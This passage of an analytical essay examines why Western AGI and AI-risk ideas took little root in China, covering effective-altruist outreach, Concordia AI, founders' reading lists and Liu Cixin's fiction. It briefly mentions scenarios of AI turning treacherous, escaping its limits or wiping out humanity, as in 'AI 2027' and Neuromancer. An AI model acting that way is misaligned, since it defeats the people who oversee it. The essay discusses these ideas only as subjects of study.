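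The essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label captures something. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. They can argue about this only because both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on nearly everything that matters in politics. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share assumptions as if they shared beliefs, and anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as if they held them all. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy.

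Torres's definition is open to this objection because it counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". Altman, Musk, Yudkowsky and MacAskill all qualify, and they disagree about whether to build AGI, how fast, and how likely it is to kill everyone. Torres knows this and says that "doomers" and "accelerationists" differ mainly in the probability they give to disaster. But to explain why some executives fear AGI, we need to explain why they differ on that probability, and a category that includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky can't do so.

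Brennan also disputes the account of how people who worry about AI reason. Brennan argues that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of helping trillions of people not yet born. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI soon and think the danger is considerable, and someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years needs no special philosophy to be alarmed. This describes most of the executives here fairly well. Altman's 2015 posts and Amodei's 2026 essays are about people who are alive now. But the conversation Gebru remembers suggests that some people at the edges of the movement did once argue from tiny probabilities.

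A different reply is that an argument's origins do not refute it. Kepler cast horoscopes, but that does not make his laws of planetary motion less accurate. Whether Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn depends on how AI systems behave when they are strong enough to get away with misbehaving, not on Julian Huxley's views. Origins matter more when people ask others to trust their judgement. If somebody believes in a coming catastrophe only because everyone in their social circle does, outsiders have reason to discount the opinion, though they still have to answer the argument for it.

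If a group of Anglo-American ideologies is what makes companies want AGI, as the TESCREAL thesis holds, people outside those circles should want it less. But in China, Liang, Yang, Tang and Yan want it as openly as Altman does. Unless they also learned the goal from those circles, people can evidently come to want AGI without their influence, even if that influence is necessary for people to fear it.

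## How little of these networks reached China, and why

At least two people from the Western AGI movement carried its goal to China in person, years before DeepSeek or Zhipu existed. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, taught at Wuhan and Xiamen universities after 2006 and retired in late 2010, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hugo de Garis*. He worked on an artificial brain there even though he had predicted, in a 2005 book, that a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to forbid them would kill billions. *The China-Brain Project* (2009), by de Garis, Shi and colleagues, describes a plan to spend 10.5 million yuan over four years on China's first artificial brain. The team would evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 small neural networks on special hardware, then connect them according to designs by human "brain architects" to control a robot's behaviour.

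Goertzel, who co-wrote the paper, spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009 and organised the first AGI Summer School at de Garis's laboratory in Xiamen. Fewer students came than he had hoped, Goertzel (2009) recalls in *Will China Build AGI First?*, and most were from universities in the surrounding province. P2P Foundation's *Ben Goertzel* lists a research professorship at Xiamen and an advisory post at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. It is less clear how long he spent in Xiamen. In 2009 he was still wondering whether to move to China or go for one semester a year. By 2016 he was chief scientist of two Hong Kong companies, according to Boao Forum's *Ben Goertzel* (2016), a page from an annual conference of politicians and executives in southern China.

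Goertzel noticed that his Chinese students were less sceptical of human-level AI than Americans were. China had never had an "AI winter", when funders give up on the field, and its funding agencies treated AGI like any other advanced technology. This may help explain why no separate movement formed there. American believers in AGI founded their own institute and conference partly because academics laughed at them, and Chinese students with the same interest had less reason to seek out like-minded people outside their universities.

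Goertzel also taught students to pursue AGI without teaching them much fear of it. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AGI didn't worry him because he and de Garis would publish their code for everyone, though he admitted that nothing could guarantee safety. So even a student who accepted everything taught at Xiamen might well have left wanting AGI and feeling calm about it. Nobody has connected any of the four Chinese founders with the school.

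### Books first, readers' groups later

Much of the networks' reading list is available in Chinese. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in Chinese in 2011, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, and *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book about several possible futures with superhuman AI, in 2018. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, interviewed Bill Gates in March 2015, Gates said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence*.

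Two more books appeared in Chinese in the early 2020s. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2020) proposes a new way of designing AI so that people can live safely with machines cleverer than themselves. Its Chinese title is *AI新生*, roughly "AI reborn". Ord's *The Precipice* became *危崖*, "dangerous cliff". People from the movement did help with these translations. gpcn, a pseudonymous member of the effective altruists' forum, writes that a growing group working on China and global priorities helped support both. In the same post, gpcn still advises against broad outreach in China.

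That advice goes back to 2018, when Benjamin Todd warned effective altruists not to rush to translate their ideas into other languages, especially Chinese. Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He had lived in China for almost a year, spoke some Chinese, and had spent the previous year studying how the movement might develop there.

He began with what he called lock-in. First impressions of a movement are hard to undo because articles and websites stay online for years. His own charity had once promoted taking a well-paid job to give the money away, and people still thought this was its main advice long after it had said otherwise. In China, a bad first impression could also lead to censorship.

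Translation was another obstacle. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that suggests great self-sacrifice. The name also sounded foreign, and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, looked much like 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game Resident Evil. Examples that worked in Oxford would not persuade people in China either. Todd suggested quoting Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who taught universal concern for others around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He also doubted that appeals for African charities would work in a country where few people give abroad and foreign non-profits are not allowed to raise money.

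Todd's third reason was that the English material was out of date. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015), the obvious book to translate, is mostly about charity and global health, but by 2018 Todd and his colleagues thought global catastrophic risks were more urgent. A quick translation would have given Chinese readers the part of effective altruism least related to AI.

Finally, he thought mass outreach was inefficient in any language. He reasoned that someone who puts in ten times the effort and works ten times as effectively does a hundred times as much good, so finding one such person is better than reaching dozens who are mildly interested. He wanted the movement to start with conversations between people who knew both effective altruism and China, build a community of about a hundred, and test written material on them before publishing anything. He suggested that they ask what MacAskill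 would have written if he were Chinese, rather than translate MacAskill's work.

Other forum members were only partly convinced. One objected that these were mostly arguments against publicity, and that small groups abroad were asking for texts in their own languages and would otherwise have to struggle through English or manage on their own. A Czech organiser thought his country's experience showed that waiting might be unnecessary, though he agreed that China was an extremely hard case. Someone who had helped build the movement in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd, because newspapers there kept returning to Singer's views on infanticide. Todd later became keener on expansion, and said he should have stressed that the movement ought to invest heavily once it had a capable local team.

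Effective altruism's absence from China was therefore partly deliberate. But Todd's argument can't account for much of the gap on its own. It came three years after OpenAI was founded, and it concerned only effective altruism, not the rationalists or singularitarians, who had never had a policy on China.

### Concordia AI and the safety community

Brian Tse is close to the sort of person Todd hoped for. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In *Chinese AI*, an interview recorded in 2025 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says he started in the field at Tsinghua University about ten years earlier, when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made him curious about how society would govern such systems. He then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. He also presented his work at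 DeepMind and, around 2019, advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Back in Beijing, he helped write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and around 2020 he founded Concordia AI, known in Chinese as 安远 (Anyuan).

Concordia is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It takes part in the committees that write China's AI standards, helps companies draw up safety procedures, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. It and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. Tse also sits on the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. His exposure to the British and American networks is as well documented as that of many people at Anthropic. He has used it to work through official channels, and Concordia has not tried to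 build a Chinese LessWrong.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told Tse that people at the American labs have known each other for years and have all read Yudkowsky, whether or not they agree with him. He asked whether the Chinese AI centres had a similar common culture. Tse answered that technology and policy circles are much more intertwined in China than in America, so views on policy may be more uniform. He named no author or book. This is one person's unprepared answer, but Tse is unusually well placed to know of a Chinese canon if there is one.

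Lao Mein (2023) gave a much harsher judgement in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted on LessWrong in April 2023. Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for more than five years, Lao Mein wrote, "and I see no field." Lao Mein also dismissed the hope of some people in the West that China's new draft rules for chatbots meant Beijing was coming to share Yudkowsky's views. A pseudonymous writer who speaks as someone living in China, Lao Mein had looked through the country's effective-altruist, rationalist and AI safety forums. Most of the people there were expatriates or lived outside China, and most posts were in English and repeated Western ideas. Anyuan was the only significant safety group, and it was still busy recruiting. Only one group did technical research on making AI follow human intentions, and its founder was funding it himself.

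Several readers disagreed. One complained that the post had almost no evidence or links. Another, who had left China in 2015, said their recent interview about AI safety with the Chinese magazine 三联生活周刊 had attracted more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. A third said he and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy had written about existential risk for a Chinese academic newspaper at its invitation. Lao Mein had ridiculed the idea of translating Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced many Westerners to the rationalists, but a reader pointed out that a translation already existed and had good reviews. When another reader asked for links to the forums, Lao Mein conceded that the main ones were invitation-only and added, "I should probably dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions."

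That concession matters because a search of forums founded by Western-style effective altruists will mostly find people like them. Lao Mein's account of colleagues at work is more useful. They found AI risk interesting, didn't dismiss it as strange or false, and said they might change jobs if someone paid well for work on it, but then they went back to what they were doing. If other engineers react like this, they lack a group of people who would keep them thinking about AI risk more than they lack exposure to the idea.

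Some of those groups have appeared since. By 2025 Concordia counted about 31 groups in China that had each published at least a few papers on AI safety. Established Chinese AI experts had also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment. Lao Mein's prediction that there would still be no field five years later already looks too pessimistic. But this growth has come through universities and official bodies, and it began after the Chinese founders had chosen their goal.

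### Is there a Chinese LessWrong, or a Chinese Yudkowsky?

The nearest Chinese counterpart to LessWrong might be Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with engineers. Afra Wang, a writer who moves between the Chinese and Californian technology scenes, raised this comparison with an AI engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, whom she calls H. In *Topology of "China AI"*, her edited version of their conversation, Wang calls Zhihu closer to 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for its crudeness. She thinks Zhihu's design rewards confident pronouncements, especially from young male graduates of Tsinghua, and that its users like to treat manufacturing strength as the answer to everything.

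H was more generous and agreed that Zhihu plays something like LessWrong's part, but only because there is nowhere better. Weibo, the Chinese equivalent of X, has in his view collapsed as a place for such discussion, and WeChat is built for private groups. People discuss technical questions on Zhihu, but he finds its social side too weak to sustain a long argument. He also misses the willingness of people on X to contradict someone important. He said leading AI figures in China live in comfortable bubbles where neither companies nor local governments challenge them. When ChatGPT appeared, H deleted Zhihu and started spending his time on LessWrong.

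A site that offers a hundred separate answers can spread the idea that AI is dangerous without producing anyone who has defended it for ten years. However, the comparison comes from one unnamed man who prefers English-language forums, and Wang warns that one person's account is limited.

Wang also makes a broader claim in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), that China has no AI prophets, meaning public figures who are half technical and half moral. She writes that it is hard to find a Chinese equivalent of Sutskever, who understands the technology and can make others see a future that is both frightening and attractive, and harder still to find a Yudkowsky or a Tallinn, whose subject is existential risk. Several Chinese scientists have said they fear AGI, which is consistent with her claim. The claim rests on her own knowledge of the industry rather than a count, and she could have missed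 someone, since a Chinese Yudkowsky in 2005 would have been as obscure as the American one was.

She added that things seemed to be changing, because she had just heard Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announce that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence would follow. In her translation of his speech, Wu describes machines that improve themselves, speaks of a "moment of singularity", and promises cures for diseases and interstellar travel, but mentions no danger. He had adopted Kurzweil's optimistic version of the singularitarian forecast.

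Chinese AI hobbyists also seem to read little from these networks. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined "Way to AGI", a collaborative site with more than two million visitors. Of the 129 foreign sources it recommends, she counted only three with an explicit focus on AGI, including Yudkowsky and Goertzel. About a third of the 24 sources starred as essential are about investment. Only two of the site's hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and both are by the same person, who remarked in one that there was no point in merely talking about its problems. Most of the rest are about building and selling chatbots. The wiki is weak evidence about Liang or Tang, who are not beginners looking for a quick income, but it does show that a very large audience can have a link to Yudkowsky and still be interested mainly in other things.

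### American essays in Chinese media

The best evidence that these ideas now reach China is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese articles, posts and threads about four American works on superintelligence. He found more than twenty pieces each on "AI 2027" and Amodei's January 2026 essay, and estimates that each of these two works reached over a million readers. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence and, in one of its two endings, the machines wipe out humanity. Two older works, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by a group around the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, had audiences in the hundreds of thousands.

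The coverage was quick and mostly respectful. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him gentle and elegant. About 85 per cent of the pieces took no position on the work they described. Zhihu's threads on Amodei's essay had almost 280,000 views in total. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already gone over a cliff.

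Chinese readers often got an edited version, however. All four works discuss US-China rivalry at length, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese pieces mentioned it, and only 18 per cent of those on Amodei's essay did. A prominent financial site translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Since the originals are freely accessible in China and some writers did discuss these passages, Duff thinks individual editors made most of the cuts themselves, out of caution or because their readers prefer technology to geopolitics. Some cuts also removed warnings about AI. One uploader on the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two "AI 2027" authors, and the missing part included the discussion of how the machines' goals might go wrong.

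Duff's data support a weaker claim than his conclusion that Chinese developers are now less likely to build advanced systems while naive about losing control of them. A million people reading a neutral summary is some exposure, but he didn't measure what they thought before or afterwards, and reading a summary on a phone involves much less contact than Altman had with the people who read his drafts. The timing also makes it hard to explain the founders' beliefs this way, because the oldest of the four works dates from 2024, when all four Chinese companies already existed.

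### Why so little took root

Law, language, money and suspicion of American motives all contributed to the absence of these networks in China, but not all at the same time. In America, the networks had their decisive influence between about 2000 and 2015. Causes that appeared later can explain why China didn't catch up, but not why nothing similar happened there in the first place.

The Singularity Institute began as a tiny charity with unusual views and a few rich supporters, and American law lets almost anyone start such a charity. In China an independent association normally has to register with the government, and for much of this period most kinds also needed an official sponsor. A law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profits to find such a sponsor and register with the police, and bars them from raising money in the country. These rules favour organizations that are useful to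 a ministry, a university or a company, and Concordia is useful to all three. A group of amateurs who thought the national AI plan might lead to human extinction would probably have struggled to find an official sponsor, although nothing stopped amateurs from meeting informally or writing online.

The language barrier mattered most in the early years. Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong run to hundreds of thousands of words and are full of in-jokes and references to American science fiction, and few Chinese students would have read them for pleasure. But Chinese AI researchers read papers in English every day, and H reads LessWrong. Bostrom's book has been available in Chinese since 2015, and translations of a new essay can now appear within a day. English was only a small barrier for the founder of an AI lab, though a real one for ordinary readers. If founders haven't read Yudkowsky, it is more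 likely because nobody they respected told them to.

The contrast with California is sharpest in funding. Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for institutes, conferences and careers long before they could expect any return. Zhu Xiaohu, the Chinese researcher who was funding his own group in 2023, had been unable to navigate the Western grant system and had no money from Chinese effective altruists either. Lao Mein guessed that Zhu and the effective altruists had each assumed the other would already have been in touch if he needed funding. Someone from Zhu's group joined the discussion and confirmed that lack of funds was slowing the work. Lao Mein thought the deeper problem was cultural, since people around him regarded giving to charity as naive and could remember being poor themselves. The reader who had left China in 2015 knew many young Chinese who cared about altruism and equality, and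 objected to such sweeping descriptions of a very large country. Both relied only on acquaintances for evidence. The shortage of donors is better supported, because Zhu's group actually lacked funds.

Suspicion that AI safety serves to hold China back is easy to find today. Chinese state media called the American proposal for a slowdown self-serving, and some readers of "AI 2027" on Zhihu suspected that it was meant to influence American policy against China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated a country that had supplied so many of the company's staff. Lao Mein thought no sensible Chinese scientist would tell a friend in the Politburo that some fringe Americans wanted a treaty to limit AI while their government was doing its best to cripple China's AI.

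The suspicion has some basis. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had funded OpenAI two years earlier, gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Researchers there published detailed proposals for keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, and one of them, Saif Khan, later worked on technology policy at the White House. The United States imposed sweeping controls of this kind in October 2022. Effective altruists had been writing about AI risk for years before anyone proposed the controls, and the government gave its own military reasons for them, so the grant doesn't show that the concern was invented as a pretext. American companies have also used China as an argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page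 newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Amodei calls for both caution and tighter chip controls in the same essays, so a Chinese executive could notice the connection without knowing about any grants.

But the controls came seven years after OpenAI was founded, so resentment of them can't be why the networks didn't become established in China while they were growing in California. That resentment hasn't kept Chinese readers away from Amodei since, although many of them read him without the passages most likely to offend them. Tse sees less fear of the United States in Chinese AI circles than Americans show of China. Suspicion probably does affect what a Chinese founder can gain by agreeing with the warning in public. Even if he finds it plausible, he would be repeating the argument of a competitor who wants to cut off his supply of chips.

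## Science fiction and founders' reading in the two countries

Founders in Beijing and Hangzhou had read plenty about the future, even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. A cultural version of the lineage explanation is that fiction gave American and Chinese tech leaders different fears. On this account, Americans grew up with stories about machines that turn on their makers or care for them, so they ask whether AI will obey. Chinese founders grew up with stories of martial-arts heroes and later read Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the threat is a more advanced civilisation, so they worry about falling behind a rival. If this is right, the two groups could be equally anxious and still issue different warnings.

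### Two lists of books

In August 2024 Tanner Greer, an essayist who writes mostly about China, challenged his Twitter followers to define Silicon Valley's "vague tech canon". Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, replied with a list of 46 titles, which Greer reproduces in *The Silicon Valley Canon*. Collison was trying to cover the ideas that had influenced people in the Valley, not recommending the titles.

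Many of the 46 entries on the list are biographies or histories of technology companies. Only three are plainly science fiction, and none is about an AI that escapes control. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* follows scholars who try to shorten the dark age after a galactic empire falls. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, a military school trains a boy who wipes out an alien species. In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, an interactive book brings up a poor girl. The entries that warn about AI are nonfiction: LessWrong, Scott Alexander's blog and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Others who replied to Greer added more novels, including Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, in which an AI schemes to escape the limits on it. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, added Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

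Greer's essay prompted Wang, in *The China Tech Canon* (2025), to ask what Chinese founders read. She had no list to start from, so she collected forewords, speeches, archived posts and remarks on Chinese technology podcasts. She doubts that a single Chinese canon exists, because a founder who came of age under Mao has little in common with one who has just returned from Stanford. Her essay also covers a few Americans, and the table gives her clearest examples from both countries.

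| Person | Company | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi | *Fire in the Valley*, a history of early personal computing, as a student in 1987; later *The Lean Startup* |
| Wang Xing | Meituan | Peter Thiel's *Zero to One*, which he regularly recommends |
| Pony Ma | Tencent | Clay Shirky's *Cognitive Surplus*, for which he wrote a Chinese foreword |
| Zhang Xiaolong | Tencent (WeChat) | Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* |
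| Robin Li | Baidu | Ben Horowitz's *The Hard Thing About Hard Things*, Ray Dalio, Malcolm Gladwell |
| Jack Ma | Alibaba | Jin Yong's martial-arts novels |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | Robert Heinlein's novels of space travel |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Banks's Culture novels |
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, Palantir | *The Lord of the Rings* |

Chinese founders also use books that Californian founders would be unlikely to list. Founders and their managers read Mao's *Selected Works* as a tactical manual. They adapted his strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside into a plan for winning customers in small towns before big cities, which is how PDD, the owner of the shopping app Temu, grew. Wang thinks Confucius and the ancient Legalists, who wrote about reward and punishment, shape ideas about authority even though they rarely appear on reading lists. Companies also study policy documents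 line by line.

Six of Collison's titles appear in Wang's essay, including *Zero to One* and Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, but LessWrong, *Superintelligence* and Kurzweil do not. Wang Xing therefore absorbed Peter Thiel's business advice, apparently without the worries of Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel had funded. The lineage explanation would predict this, but the comparison is rough because Collison described a whole milieu from memory, Wang gathered individual cases, and neither counted readers. Of the four founders whose AGI goals opened this inquiry, Wang covers only Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. Liang Wenfeng wrote a preface for the Chinese edition of a biography of Jim Simons, the mathematician who made a fortune by trading with algorithms. This fits the hedge fund Liang ran before DeepSeek but is not evidence of his view of AGI.

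### Kevin Kelly's following in China

The Californian futurist with the largest Chinese audience is Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. Zhang Xiaolong, who created the messaging app WeChat, made Kelly's work required reading at Tencent and said that a product manager who hadn't read Kelly's *Out of Control* had an incomplete knowledge structure. Kelly often lectures at Chinese universities and companies. Wang writes that Kelly and a Chinese co-author, Wu Chen, recently published a book about 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, with no English edition announced.

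Kelly's view of control is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. *Out of Control* (1994) compares beehives, ecosystems and computer networks, and argues that engineers who want machines as capable as living things will have to give up some control over them. Kelly welcomes this. In *What Technology Wants* he describes technology as a force with tendencies of its own, and in 2017 he published an essay calling superhuman AI a myth. A Tencent manager who took Kelly seriously would have encountered the idea that machines escape their makers' control as a principle of good design.

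Chinese technologists imported a great deal of Californian thinking about the future, mostly the optimistic part, and Kelly's popularity is one example. Wang suggests that his almost Daoist view of the cosmos appealed to readers who like grand frameworks, and that his idea of autonomous technology was compatible with official talk of "indigenous innovation". She doesn't claim that he made anyone calm about AGI, and some readers, such as product managers, may well have read him for practical advice on designing apps.

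### Asimov, Banks and *The Terminator*

English-language science fiction portrays thinking machines in conflicting ways. In Asimov's robot stories, robots have built-in laws that forbid them to harm people and require them to obey human orders, and most of the plots show how such rules go wrong. Banks's Culture is a rich and peaceful civilisation run by superintelligent Minds, which treat people roughly as good hosts treat guests. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity.

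Founders have cited both hopeful and frightening science fiction. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in Banks's Culture novels, and in a June 2014 television interview he mentioned *The Terminator* while explaining why he kept an eye on AI. Wang reports that Bezos invoked the Culture when he dreamed of giant space habitats free from scarcity. Amodei ended his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with a reference to *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture wins a cruel empire's own game.

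Banks's novels portray superintelligence favorably, but the founders who admire them disagree about its risks, so fiction does not seem to have set their fears. Bezos is fairly relaxed, and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Musk and Amodei enjoyed the same novels but became two of the most outspoken people warning about AI.

The executives who warn about AI also tend to distance themselves from the films. Altman wrote in his 2015 post that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil like the ones in science fiction, because it might simply not care about people. In January 2026 Amodei published the fullest American warning about AI, an essay in which he complained that some early warnings had sounded like science fiction. Its central image comes from *Contact*, a film about aliens that has no dangerous AI in it. In the scene that opens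 the essay, the heroine says she would ask a more advanced civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself.

### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's trilogy began as a magazine serial in 2006. In it, the Trisolarans, a far more advanced species whose planet suffers under three unpredictable suns, are coming to take over Earth. In the second volume, *The Dark Forest*, a sociologist named Luo Ji works out why the universe seems silent. In *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, Zhang (2024) lays out Luo's theory as follows.

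1. Every civilisation needs above all to survive.

2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Sooner or later they will compete for it.

3. Civilisation A cannot tell whether civilisation B is friendly. Nor can it tell whether B thinks A is friendly, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is friendly, and so on without end. Luo calls this the chain of suspicion. Two people in a room can break it by talking, but a message between stars takes years or centuries.

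4. A weak civilisation may not stay weak. Humanity spent perhaps a hundred thousand years as hunter-gatherers and then went from steam engines to nuclear weapons in about two hundred. Such a leap, which Luo calls a technological explosion, could turn a harmless neighbour into a deadly one before anyone notices.

5. Anyone who knows where a civilisation is can destroy it from a distance.

Luo concludes that every civilisation is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who must keep quiet and shoot at the first sign of other life. Even a kind civilisation has to behave this way, because it cannot prove that it is kind, and wrongly trusting another civilisation could be fatal.

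A small calculation shows which premise carries most of the weight. Let p be the chance that a neighbour left alone will eventually destroy you, q the chance that your own shot reveals your position to someone who then destroys you, c the cost of the shot, and L the loss if you die. Shooting makes sense when

pL > qL + c, which is the same as p − q > c/L.

When L is the survival of a civilisation, c/L is close to zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than q. The dark forest conclusion therefore depends more on being able to attack undetected than on having hostile neighbours. States on Earth know where their rivals are, can retaliate and can send inspectors, so q is high and they can shorten the chain of suspicion. Anyone who applies the dark forest to the United States and China has to explain why these differences don't matter.

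The argument is not especially Chinese either, since, as Zhang points out, it closely resembles neorealism, the American school of international relations associated with Kenneth Waltz. Neorealism also starts from the assumption that states put survival first and can never be sure of each other's intentions.

### The danger in the trilogy

The most impressive computers in the trilogy are the Trisolarans' sophons, each folded into a single proton, which spy on Earth and sabotage its physics experiments. They are dangerous to humans because they faithfully carry out the Trisolarans' orders. The deaths in the trilogy do not come from people losing control of a machine.

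Luo deters the Trisolarans from attacking by threatening to broadcast their position to the universe, which would doom both worlds. The Trisolarans put the chance that he would carry out the threat at about 90 per cent. When the gentler Cheng Xin succeeds him, they put hers at 10 per cent and attack at once. She cannot bring herself to send the signal, though a human ship far from Earth later does. Humanity then outlaws research into light-speed travel, partly because people fear that the super-rich would abuse it. When an unknown civilisation flattens the solar system into two dimensions, almost nobody can escape.

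The characters forgo a dangerous technology out of decency and caution, and they die because they lack it. Zhang quotes Liu defending this reading of Cheng Xin, saying that she cares about her own conscience and not about the consequences. An executive who took the plot as a lesson about AI would oppose a slowdown, though no Chinese AI founder is on record as drawing that lesson.

Luo's reasoning about alien civilizations also resembles Bostrom's about superintelligence. Nobody can check the real goals of an AI system that behaves well while it is weak, or of a civilization that sends a friendly message from another star. In both cases, a sudden jump in ability leaves no time to correct a mistake. A reader of Liu could come to fear superintelligence by applying much the same argument to AI.

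### How businesspeople use Liu's terms

Liu recalled in Reactor's *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014) that Chinese internet entrepreneurs had unexpectedly taken up the books and debated the dark forest and the attack on the solar system as metaphors for ruthless competition between web companies. Wang adds that the terms are now common shorthand in boardrooms and policy circles, and that people have written many essays on "Three-Body management science".

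Each term has a fairly settled use. A dark forest is a market where a company that attracts attention gets attacked. A chain of suspicion explains why two firms with a shared interest fail to cooperate. A technological explosion is the sudden leap that lets a small competitor overtake a large one. The most popular term is the dimensional reduction strike, 降维打击, in which a company wins by removing what its rivals' businesses depend on. The security company 360 did something like this when it gave away its antivirus software while its competitors were charging for theirs.

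All of these terms describe other companies. An executive who uses them daily has many words for being overtaken but no special word for a product that deceives its makers. He could easily borrow one, though, as Eddie Wu of Alibaba borrowed "singularity".

### Liu Cixin on AI

Liu has talked about AI more and more often, and not always consistently. In March 2025 he said that AI might replace writers in ten to twenty years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). VEJA's *Cixin Liu, o autor futurista chinês* (2026), a Brazilian magazine profile, reports that he also worries about surveillance.

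Liu made his bleakest remarks on 28 March 2026, at a forum on science fiction and technology, where he spoke alongside an investor, an astrophysicist and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360. According to the transcript, *现实的引力与想象的边界* (2026), Liu expected people to hand AI the dull work first and the important decisions later. He called this a road of no return. AI might be willing to give power back, he said, but by then people would neither want it nor know how to use it, and they would have lost control of the world. When the investor suggested that humans and machines would merge, Liu replied that this idea was perhaps a way for people to console themselves. He said AI would pass humans like an express train, and adding a small human part to something so far ahead would hardly matter.

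By October, Liu sounded warmer towards AI. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), published in English on the 22nd, he professed "a strong affection for AI". He said evolution had fitted humans for the wilderness and not for space, so AI may have to carry Earth's civilisation outwards. "That future may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful," he said. He thought the usual idea of a singularity might be too simple, since humanity still had many options. He now considered a merger of people and machines more likely, an idea he had dismissed in March.

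Liu accepts that AI could displace humanity but doesn't treat this as the worst possible outcome. That puts him closer to Larry Page, who called Musk a "specieist", than to Musk. He also told the newspaper that he might now hesitate over some of the trilogy's darker themes, which he described as devices to hold readers' attention. He said he sometimes feels that he lit a fire he can no longer control.

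Zhou was more worried than Liu about the near term. He predicted that programmers would delegate more and more code to AI until nobody could write or check it, and that people might lose control of software altogether. He thought an all-knowing, godlike AI was unrealistic for now, but said that building one could be a disaster for humanity. He still hoped that people would live peacefully alongside ten billion AI agents. Zhou, a well-known Chinese founder, publicly discussed losing control of AI at a forum organised by an official science-education institute, and the institute's network published his remarks.

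### Chinese stories about machines

Chinese science fiction has its own stories about intelligent machines. Wang Jinkang's *行歌三叠* won first prize for novels in a science fiction competition in March 2026. As 彭 (2026) describes it in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗*, a superintelligence called Big Mama builds people a perfect world, where they live in comfort and slowly lose the will to do anything. Big Mama is much like one of Banks's Minds, but Wang is less trusting of such a machine than Banks. Paper Republic's *Wired on Chen Qiufan and Chinese Sci-Fi* quotes a report that the technology industry had embraced the novelist Chen Qiufan "as a kind of oracle", and an institute run by investor Kai-Fu Lee's company built a program to write in Chen's style.

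Chinese writers are not uniformly optimistic about technology either. In a 2014 essay, Liu described an older literature in which science was always a force for good and aliens arrived as patient teachers, and wrote that this optimism had almost completely vanished. He thought younger writers were anxious about technological progress. Optimistic fiction would therefore be a better explanation for calm among readers of the 1950s than among Chinese founders who read the fiction of the past twenty years.

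### Jin Yong's novels and the industrial party

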